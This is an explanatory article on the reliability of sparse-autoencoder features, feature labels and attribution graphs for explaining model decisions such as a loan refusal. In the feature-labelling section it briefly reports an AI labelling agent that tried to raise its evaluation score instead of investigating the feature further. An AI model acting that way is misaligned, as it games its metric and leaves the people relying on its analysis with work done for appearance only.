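Nobody has a list of a real model's features to check a dictionary against, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a design in which smaller dictionaries nest inside larger ones. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, neither of which is known for a real model.

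When all the planted features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. A planted feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned feature was above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on the number of active features for every token, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

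A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without having the right features, because many sets of directions can rebuild the same activations. The activation (2.0, 1.1) from the earlier example is 1.175 times (1, 0) plus 1.375 times (0.6, 0.8), but it is also 2.0 times (1, 0) plus 1.1 times (0, 1). The reconstruction error is zero both times, so we can't use it to determine which pair produced the activation. Sparsity should narrow the options, but evidently many remain when there are 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions.

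Korznikov and colleagues then made the frequencies uneven, as they are in real text. The rarest features could appear about once in 300,000 activations and the most common about once in 16. All four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This is a problem for complex queries, where the answer may depend on an unusual clause or a rare combination of facts.

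The planted features occurred independently of one another, whereas real concepts often occur together. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions, and the other types did much worse. These results are not enough reason for a regulator to insist on TopK. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that its success is peculiar to the artificial data, because on a real model TopK dictionaries scored little better than partly random ones. But they also argue that such scores don't reveal whether a dictionary has the right features. If they are right, the scores can't show whether TopK's success extends to real models.

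### Dictionaries with random parts

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can tell a trained dictionary from one that has had little chance to learn. They took the two halves of an SAE, the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and the decoder, which holds the features' directions, and restricted one half at a time:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. Training can only adjust when each feature is active.
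- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine which activations each feature responds to. Training adjusts the feature's threshold and its direction.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In the interpretability test, one language model labeled a feature and another used the label to predict which passages activate it. Probing measured how well a single feature predicts a concept such as a text's sentiment or programming language. Causal editing tested whether changing features could, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

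The best frozen variant scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But a different variant came out best on different tests, as the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
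| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across all the models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the random ones in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, but the margins were small. If a developer reports a probing score of 0.70, a regulator has little reason to believe that the dictionary contains the model's own units, because a dictionary with random directions can score about as well.

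Korznikov and colleagues describe the result as a criticism of the evaluation methods, and it does not prove that trained features are meaningless. The frozen dictionaries are only partly random, because half of each one learns freely from real activations. Among 73,728 random directions, some will also correlate with almost any concept by chance.

The soft-frozen decoder needs particular caution because its features can still learn a good deal within their limit. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given direction lying within the decoder's reach is below 1 in 10³¹⁵, which rules out a close match with a feature of the model but not a partial one. For example, a feature that starts at (0, 1) can move to (0.6, 0.8), where it has a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and 0.6 with (1, 0). By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically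 have a similarity of about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with a direction at right angles to the starting one. The dictionary still scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing under that limit, so partial learning probably doesn't explain the whole result.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a different control that supports the same conclusion. SAEs were trained on language models whose own weights were random, so there were no learned concepts to find. In many settings, their interpretability and reconstruction scores were similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. Neither study tested transcoders, so it is still unknown how much better than random the features in an attribution graph are.

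### Training the same dictionary twice

If a dictionary contained the model's own units, training it again from different random weights should give roughly the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed that sets the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both closely matched those of the same feature in the other dictionary. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features for the small model Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 each. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in no other run.

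Many unshared features were easy to interpret. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and the feature's label predicted its activity well. The most similar feature in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. An analyst using the other run's dictionary would have had no good way to mention those country names.

Agreement between seeds generally falls as dictionaries grow. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features matched between seeds in dictionaries of 512 features, 87.0% in dictionaries of 4,096 and 54.5% in dictionaries of 32,768, though the largest also allowed twice as many active features. However, about 73% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries also had counterparts in every larger dictionary. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind used the same seed for all its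 public Gemma dictionaries, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it appears.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the most substantial reply to this pessimism. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. This figure cannot be compared directly with 30% or 42%, because the models and sizes differ and the matching used only the decoder. About half of the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

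Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly compensates for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words. These results are reassuring for an explanation that relies on the main features, but features with a small average effect could still have a larger effect on one applicant's file.

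The unstable features were not pure noise, because as a group they covered nearly the same region of the activation space in every run. Each run divided that region differently, much as two people can correctly describe the same position on a map using north and east or north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 planted features lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared about 25% of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time.

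Some concepts may have no natural dividing lines. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that many concepts form continuous curved surfaces, which an SAE can cover piece by piece with separate features. If a model represents income in this way, one dictionary might divide it at €2,000 a month and another at €2,500. Both could be accurate, but the cutoff for what a report calls "the low-income feature" would depend on the dictionary used.

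Gerasimov and colleagues also compared types of SAE on the same GPT-2 layer:

| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

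ReLU, the oldest type, is the most repeatable and the least accurate. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels, gives up some accuracy for more stability. Longer training helps only up to a point, since about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues got a better result by pooling the features of several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often and training the new dictionary briefly. The resulting dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. *Aligned Training* (2026) also reports significantly better agreement between seeds on Gemma-2-2B, without pooling several runs.

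The stability of features across training runs can distinguish a trained model from a random one where interpretability scores failed to. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, while the automatic labels could still score well. Measuring stability also requires a random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that in small training runs, reconstruction can appear to have converged while dictionaries from different seeds are within 1.5% of the similarity expected from random ones. Stable features can still mislead, because every run uses the same sparsity penalty that causes absorption.

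### Two analysts, two sets of reasons

Suppose two experts analyse the same loan refusal with dictionaries that differ only in their random training seed. One reports that irregular income led to the refusal, and the other names an overdraft in March. A court couldn't tell from the labels alone whether the dictionaries divided the same information differently or one lacks a feature that the other has.

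*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measures how far attribution graphs from different dictionaries agree. It translates the features of one dictionary into combinations of features from another trained with a different seed. The translation reproduced 85% of the first dictionary's graph, measured by squared strength, but only 47% when limited to the features that the second dictionary had itself selected. The missing part lay on features that had narrowly missed the cutoff, so the second dictionary's own graph would leave out much of the first graph even though its features could express most of it.

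Dictionaries with different seeds may agree more on the core of an explanation than on the whole. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) uses dictionaries to find groups of related words that explain why a model scored one token above another. When two dictionaries agreed on certain words, a third recovered 72–75% of them, though the full groups varied.

Complex queries make the problem worse because their explanations have more steps. If each feature in a five-step explanation had an independent 75% chance of having a counterpart in the second dictionary, all five would have counterparts only about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). The real figure could be higher, since stable features account for most of the signal, or lower with a larger dictionary.

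The obvious precaution is to repeat the analysis with several dictionaries and rely mainly on the reasons that recur. This is practical for a small model. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each SAE. Repeating this for a CLT with 30 million features would take far more computation.

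## Naming the features and trying to prove the names wrong

Two experts who use the same dictionary can give different reasons for a loan refusal, because its features don't come with names. If one expert labels a feature "missed payments" and the other labels it "tables of dates", their reports will differ even though their numbers are the same. The applicant sees only the label, so if it is wrong, she will be misinformed about why she was refused.

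### How a feature gets its label

To label a feature, Ameisen and colleagues look at the passages on which it is most active, the output tokens it promotes, and the other features it connects to. They found it easiest to label features that respond to particular words and features that promote particular words. The first kind is common in early layers and the second in late layers. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label, and many of the intermediate steps in answering a complex query probably depend on them.

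Nobody can read passages for millions of features, so researchers automate the work. Delphi, a software library from the research group EleutherAI, gives a language model passages on which a feature is active and prompts it to describe the pattern in a label. It then scores the label with two tests. In the detection test, a language model uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, it uses the label to judge whether the feature is active on the tokens highlighted in a passage.

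Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B and judged that 19 of them failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and three were unclear or far too long. Two were wrong, including a label of "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". The other seven described the text that came before, although each feature was better explained by the word it made the model likely to write next. Delphi does not use a feature's effect on the output, so it has no good way to detect this kind of failure.

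They then asked experienced interpretability researchers to label 27 features, with tools for testing their own prompts and changing the features' strength. The researchers' labels scored 58% on detection, while Delphi's scored 85%. One researcher wrote that a feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". This label scored 59%, while Delphi's label for the same feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%.

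The experts' labels are not necessarily worse. A feature's strongest activations often follow a clear pattern, but the weaker ones, more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. An expert who describes both writes a longer label with more conditions, which is harder for the language model that scores the labels to apply. Parkhamchuk and Payne used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the scorer, and a stronger one might do better with detailed labels. Ameisen and colleagues judged labels by how useful they were in their graphs, and generally found human labels more reliable than automated ones.

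Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an AI agent that could form a hypothesis about a feature, test it and revise it. The agent scored slightly below Delphi, at 81% on detection, and tended to try to raise its score instead of investigating further. It cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so labelling all 30 million features in the dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku would cost roughly $12–51 million. Careful labelling is therefore realistic only for the features that appear in a particular explanation.

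### A wrong label that fits every example

Researchers can check a label exactly in arithmetic, because they can run the model on every problem of a given kind. Ameisen and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku with all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on text passages alone. For example, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

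A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is easy to mislabel as a feature for predicting numbers that end in 5. Both labels fit a sum such as 36 + 59, because the answer ends in 5. Only the second label fits 32 + 43, whose answer also ends in 5 but which contains neither a 6 nor a 9. A person reading only the passages with the strongest activations would never see that sum.

The wrong label would probably also do very well on a detection test. Suppose the test uses 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random passages of ordinary text. The active passages all contain sums ending in 5 and the random ones contain hardly any sums, so the wrong label scores close to 100%. If the test also included 50 sums like 32 + 43, the label would get all of those wrong and score about 67%. A detection score therefore depends heavily on which inactive passages the tester chooses.

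An experiment on one prompt might not reveal the error either. The feature promotes answers ending in 5, so under either label we would expect suppressing it on 36 + 59 to make such answers less likely. But an analyst using the wrong label would report that the model had already worked out the answer's last digit at this point, when the feature is only a step towards that digit.

Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be much less reliable in areas less tidy than arithmetic, such as refusing requests, where many features differ only slightly. The same worry applies to a bank's model, which might have separate features for late payments, disputed payments and payments postponed by agreement. Nobody can list every possible account statement to tell these features apart.

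### The case for "reasoning" features

For complex queries, some of the most valuable labels would describe reasoning itself. If a model writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before it recommends refusing an application, an analyst would like to find features for checking a result or considering an alternative. The analyst could then report that the model verified the applicant's income before it decided.

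Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, report features of this kind in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They compared reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 with formal solutions to the same problems, and chose ten words typical of the reasoning from candidates such as "maybe", "but" and "wait". They scored each of the 65,536 features in their dictionary by how strongly its activity was concentrated within a few tokens of these words, giving preference to features active around many of the ten. They read passages for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to express uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

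They tested what the features do by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes. They report full results for seven features. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 53.3% to between 56.7% and 66.7%, depending on the feature. The exam has only 30 questions, so the largest gain amounts to four more correct answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.5 percentage points to a gain of 4.

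Steering also often made the reasoning longer, by up to 18.5% on AIME. But the feature with the largest gain in accuracy made it slightly shorter, so the gain did not come just from writing more. Galichin and colleagues also found that the features exist only in the model with reasoning training, not in its base model. They conclude that specific features are causally linked to reasoning. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) starts from the similar idea that each basic reasoning behaviour has its own direction in the model's activations, and uses SAEs to look for them.

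One objection to the first step is that a search for features active around "wait" will find features that detect that word, whether or not any of them has to do with reconsidering an answer.

### Putting "reasoning" features to the test

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They count a feature as a reasoning feature only if it is clearly more active on reasoning than on other text, does not respond to ordinary text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

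They ran the tests in 22 configurations, each combining a model, a layer, a set of reasoning texts and a way of ranking features. The configurations covered six open models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the dictionary that Galichin and colleagues had trained.

Ma and colleagues first selected candidate features by comparing 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning with 1,000 passages of general web text, each 64 tokens long. They recorded every feature's highest activation in each passage, ranked the features by Cohen's d, and kept the top 100. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages for the two kinds of text, divided by the typical spread of the values. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The candidates' average d was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the 14 main configurations, so they did separate the two kinds of text.

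In the second step, they tried to activate the candidate features with text that contained no reasoning. For each feature, they found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages. In the simplest version, they put three tokens at the start of a 64-token passage. If the feature became more active, the tokens were enough to trigger it.

In the main configurations, inserting words had at least a small effect on 45–90% of the candidates. The size of the effect varied greatly between models, as these results for the mathematical reasoning texts show:

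| Model and layer | Large effect | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 63% | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |

The headline range somewhat overstates how much the features depend on single words, because it includes small effects and counts only the most effective of eight ways of inserting the words for each feature. In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, insertion raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning. So a few words fully explain some of these features and only partly explain others.

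The third step tested features on which insertion had a negligible effect. Ma and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, each feature's strongest tokens and examples, and asked it to guess what the feature detects. The model then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, and it counted if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the original reasoning. The second was a paraphrase of real reasoning, and it counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The process ended after three successful examples of each kind or ten rounds, whichever came first.

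Gemini concluded that one feature in Gemma-3-4B responds to words for handling things one by one, whether the task is mental or physical. The feature was active on a passage that multiplies 63 by 400 by first multiplying by 4 and then by 100, which alone would suggest a feature for breaking a problem into parts. But it was also strongly active on instructions for packing china, in which someone wraps the plates separately and cushions the cups individually. When the language model reworded a calculation of the time between two hours without such words, the feature was almost inactive.

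Ma and colleagues tested 248 features this way in the main configurations, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. They ran another 126 tests in the remaining eight configurations and again found none.

### Why sparsity favours the word "wait"

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests why SAEs would find cue words more easily than reasoning. Suppose that an activation during reasoning has two parts. One is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always lies along the same direction with strength a. The other is everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to the next, with overall size b, spread evenly over n other directions. Let λ be the sparsity penalty from the training formula for SAEs. Then the average squared size of the second part that survives in the feature strengths is at most

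b² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

The result depends mainly on the number of directions, n. With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the penalty reduces each strength by λ/2, or 0.25, and sets anything smaller than that to zero, so the cue keeps a strength of 0.75. If the rest is spread over 16 directions, at most 48% of its squared size remains. The limit falls to 1.4% with 100 directions and to less than a millionth with 400, because spreading a total size of 1 over 100 directions leaves only about 0.1 for each, which is below the cutoff of 0.25.

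The SAE learns the cue instead of the rest because the cue takes only one feature to represent, while the rest would take many weak ones. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs. In absorption, by contrast, a narrow feature fires in place of a broader one on some inputs.

The theorem assumes the dictionary has exactly one feature for each direction and all the directions are at right angles. A real SAE could learn a feature for a combination that occurs often, and nobody knows whether reasoning is spread as evenly as the theorem assumes. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

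### What the negative result leaves open

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by contrast. Under their deliberately strict definition, a feature that responds partly to a cue and partly to reasoning would fail the test. The model could also represent reasoning through many features together, which a test of one feature at a time would miss.

Some of the counterexamples are also open to dispute. The person packing china is planning a task in steps, which many people would call a simple form of reasoning. Some paraphrases remove the deliberation along with the wording. In one original passage, the writer works out that a problem about giving away stickers calls for subtraction, while the paraphrase states that the problem needs basic arithmetic and describes the calculation. Other counterexamples are much more convincing. One supposed reasoning feature was strongly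 active on a report by someone who "effectively" and "thoroughly" cleaned a colony's water supply. It would help to know how many features with undisputed meanings, such as one for a particular city, would pass the same tests.

Steering doesn't settle the question. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with each of the three highest-ranked features at layer 22. Accuracy on AIME was 26.7% without steering, stayed the same with one feature, and fell to 20% and 10% with the other two. On GPQA Diamond, it fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. They describe these results as minimal changes or degradations, but the largest drop was 24.3 percentage points. Steering the features most strongly linked to reasoning text did not improve the model's reasoning here, but the test covered only three features at one strength.

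They also argue that improved answers would prove little. Strengthening a feature for "wait" makes the model write "wait" more often, and a model that has just written "wait" may go on to check its work. The answers could then improve even if the feature represents only the word. This could explain the gains that Galichin and colleagues report. Ma and colleagues chose their candidate features differently, so they did not specifically test the 46 features in that study.

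Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, tried to separate reasoning strategies from the words typical of them. They looked for features that produce one of five strategies, such as backtracking or checking a result by another method, and compared steering with these features to raising the scores of words typical of that strategy. Three language models voted on whether the resulting text showed the strategy more clearly than unsteered text. On AIME problems, steering succeeded 76% of the time and raising the word scores 41%. In one example, raising the word scores made the model write "another" while it continued with the same approach, whereas steering made it try a different one.

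This is good evidence that the features do more than promote a few keywords. It is weaker evidence that they represent strategies, because Fang and colleagues steered at the model's last layer in their main experiment. Little or no computation follows that layer, so the feature must work mainly by changing the scores of many possible next words at once. With one of the two models, steering also worked well at several earlier layers, where it could affect later computation.

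Fang and colleagues criticize choosing features by their activity. When they selected features using Galichin and colleagues' score, only 33% of those features in one model and 27% in the other could steer a strategy. Selecting features by their effect on the output raised these figures to 61% and 52%.

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) offers some evidence that reasoning involves many features working together. Suppressing a reasoning model's most active features made it write longer continuations with more remarks about its own thinking but less information. This is a reason to doubt that reflective language indicates informative reasoning. The study attributes written reasoning to coordinated features rather than a separate reasoning module. Another option is to train features on whole reasoning steps, as in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026).

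These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a feature can be useful for changing how a model reasons without being a reliable sign that the model is reasoning. A report explaining a loan refusal needs a reliable sign. If a feature labelled "verification" is active in the model's reasoning about an applicant's income, the evidence so far supports saying that the model wrote in the style of someone checking a figure, but not that it checked the figure.

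### A procedure for refuting a label

An analyst can apply the same tests to any label that a report depends on. Take a feature labelled "missed payments" in the bank's model:

1. Turn the label into a prediction that can fail. The feature should be active on any statement that a borrower did not pay on time, and inactive on other mentions of payments. Decide in advance how many failures are too many.
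2. Read passages from the whole range of activation strengths, including the strength that the feature had on the applicant's file.
3. Think of a rival label that fits the same passages, and test cases on which the two disagree. If the rival is "tables of payment dates", use a table in which every payment arrived on time.
4. Insert the feature's strongest words into unrelated text, such as a football report in which a player missed a penalty and a club delayed a payment for a transfer.
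5. Express the idea without those words, for example "the March instalment never arrived". Ask someone who has not seen the activations to confirm that the meaning is the same.
6. Change the feature's strength on several different files and check that the output changes as the label predicts. This can expose a label that describes the input when the feature's main role is to promote certain words.
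7. Run the same tests on some random features and on some whose meaning is well established, to see how easily a bad label passes and how often a good one fails. Then narrow the label to what survived, and list the failures next to it in the report.

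## Tracing a multi-step answer through features, and what the trace leaves out

Even if the label "missed payments" passes every test, the applicant's file will have activated many other features, and the analyst still has to work out which features led to the refusal. Analysts usually do this with an attribution graph, which can show an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The graph also leaves out parts of the computation, and these omissions tend to matter more as questions become more complex.

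### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalization divisors, which they then hold fixed. The attention patterns are the weights that each of the many heads in an attention layer gives to the current token and every earlier one, and they determine how much information the head copies from each token. The normalization divisors are the numbers the model divides its activations by to keep them at a manageable size.

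Both sets depend on the activations in complicated ways. Once they are held constant, the computation between two features consists only of addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the direct effect of one feature on another can then be calculated exactly, but that the calculation ignores any effect a feature has on the attention patterns.

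The next step is to replace each MLP layer with transcoder features and add the error nodes. An error node has outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because the graph doesn't explain how the model produced the part of the layer's output that the node represents.

The arrow from a source feature s to a target feature t then has the value

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's strength on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the amount that one unit of the source adds to the target's score, directly or through the frozen attention heads. All the arrows into a feature add up to its score before the threshold. Take an invented "Texas" feature with three inputs:

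| Input | Strength × weight | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 | 67% |
| "State" feature | 3 × 0.2 | 0.6 | 20% |
| Error node | | 0.4 | 13% |
| Total | | 3.0 | 100% |

The analyst can say that "Dallas" supplied two-thirds of this feature's score, and that 13% came from something the dictionary does not describe.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues rank each node by its influence on the output along all possible paths. They drop the signs of the arrows and rescale them so that the inputs of each node add up to 1. The influence along one path is the product of its arrows. If "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to the output "Austin", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" has an influence of 0.67 × 0.6, or 0.40. If "Dallas" also has a direct arrow worth 0.10, its total influence is 0.50.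 For a whole graph, with A as the table of rescaled arrows and I as the identity matrix, the calculation is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A covers paths of one arrow, A² covers paths of two, and so on. By default, the researchers keep the top-ranked nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the arrows that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 arrows. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph readable.

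Finally, the analyst groups features that play the same role on this prompt. In a graph for completing an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three features as one unit. They tried several automatic methods, but none could produce all the groupings they needed.

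Automation has since improved. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model describe and group the features, which cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph. In automated scoring, its groups were at least as easy to interpret as those made by people. On arithmetic, however, its labels were too coarse to capture the known steps.

### From Dallas to Austin

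The graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas has two branches. In one, features for Dallas promote features for Texas. In the other, features for the word "capital" promote features that make the model name a capital. Both branches feed into features that promote "Austin", and both also promote that answer directly.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the branches separately in the original model. They set groups of features to a negative multiple of their original strength, because setting them to zero often changes the output too little. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results.

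Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the first branch and barely affected the second. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened the features for saying a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. We would expect these results if the model works out "Texas" and "name a capital" separately and then combines them.

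To make the model answer "Sacramento", the researchers swapped in features that stood for California in this kind of sentence. They found these features by making a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Other swaps also worked, but those using places that are not US states required a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for such places fit less naturally into this circuit.

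The more direct route from Dallas to Austin could come from many training texts that mention the two cities together. The explanation that the model identified the state and then named its capital is therefore true but incomplete, because the direct route also supported "Austin". Similarly, a bank's model might recommend refusing an applicant partly because it calculated that her debts were too high and partly because her file resembled others that were refused. A report that mentioned only the calculation would omit a reason she might want to dispute.

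The two-step pattern seems to occur in more than one model. *ADAG* (2026) notes that earlier work found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 two-step questions for Gemma-2-2B, half with a US state as the hidden step and half with a country. Their automated method found a group of features for the hidden step in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the method missed relevant features that were in the graph, and in the third, the pruned graph had none. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their strength made it more likely.

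### What the error nodes hide

The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 features active per token, but its reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it missed about a fifth of what the MLP layers produced. The largest dictionary for the smaller 18-layer model was a third of the size and had 88 active features per token, but its error was only about 11.5%.

These are averages over ordinary text, and they don't show how much the errors matter for a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues measure that with two scores. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and prompt tokens, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. Replacement is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the prompt along paths with no error nodes.

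A simple chain shows how completeness and replacement differ. Suppose a prompt token activates feature F, F activates feature G, and G promotes the output. At each step, 80% of the input comes from the previous node and 20% from an error node. Completeness is then 0.80, because every step is 80% explained. But replacement is only 0.8³, or about 0.51, because the unexplained parts build up along the chain.

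Ameisen and colleagues report scores for a representative graph, which traces how the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. When they used a separate transcoder for each layer instead of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), completeness was almost the same (0.78), but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

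Longer paths probably explain most of that drop. The average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, though this was measured on a different prompt. If 80% of each step is explained, about 60% of the influence can be traced through 2.3 steps, while at 78% per step, about 40% can be traced through 3.7. Both figures are close to the reported scores.

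Answers to complex queries are harder to trace because the traceable share of the influence shrinks with each step. If an answer depends on six consecutive steps and each is 80% explained, only about 26% of the influence can be traced from the prompt to the answer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can shorten the path by merging steps that repeat the same information, but it can't remove steps that compute different things.

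A graph can have a high replacement score and still be hard to understand. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph built from all of a model's MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph has no error nodes, but most of its neurons are hard to interpret.

The score also tends to rise when more features are active. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four types of transcoder on the same 100 prompts, and the type with the worst reconstruction came second on replacement. The paper attributes this to that type's 452 active features per token. The winning type used 360, and it beat a version that allocates the same number of features layer by layer by only 0.04 on replacement and 0.008 on completeness. Comparing two explanations by their replacement scores therefore also requires checking how many features each one uses.

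Unusual prompts are harder to trace because dictionaries have few features for rare material. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled spelling, and features related to refusal were active just before the reply. But Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. An auditor who knows only that refusal features were active knows little more than that the model refused.

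Both scores are available for each graph, so an authority can ask for the scores of the graph behind a disputed decision and should not accept the dictionary's average instead. Even when a score is good, the unexplained 20% could contain the fact that decided the case.

### What pruning removes

Pruning makes the graph readable at the cost of more unexplained influence. Ameisen and colleagues show this with a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym. They count the inputs from deleted nodes as errors:

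| Share of influence that the pruning aims to keep | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

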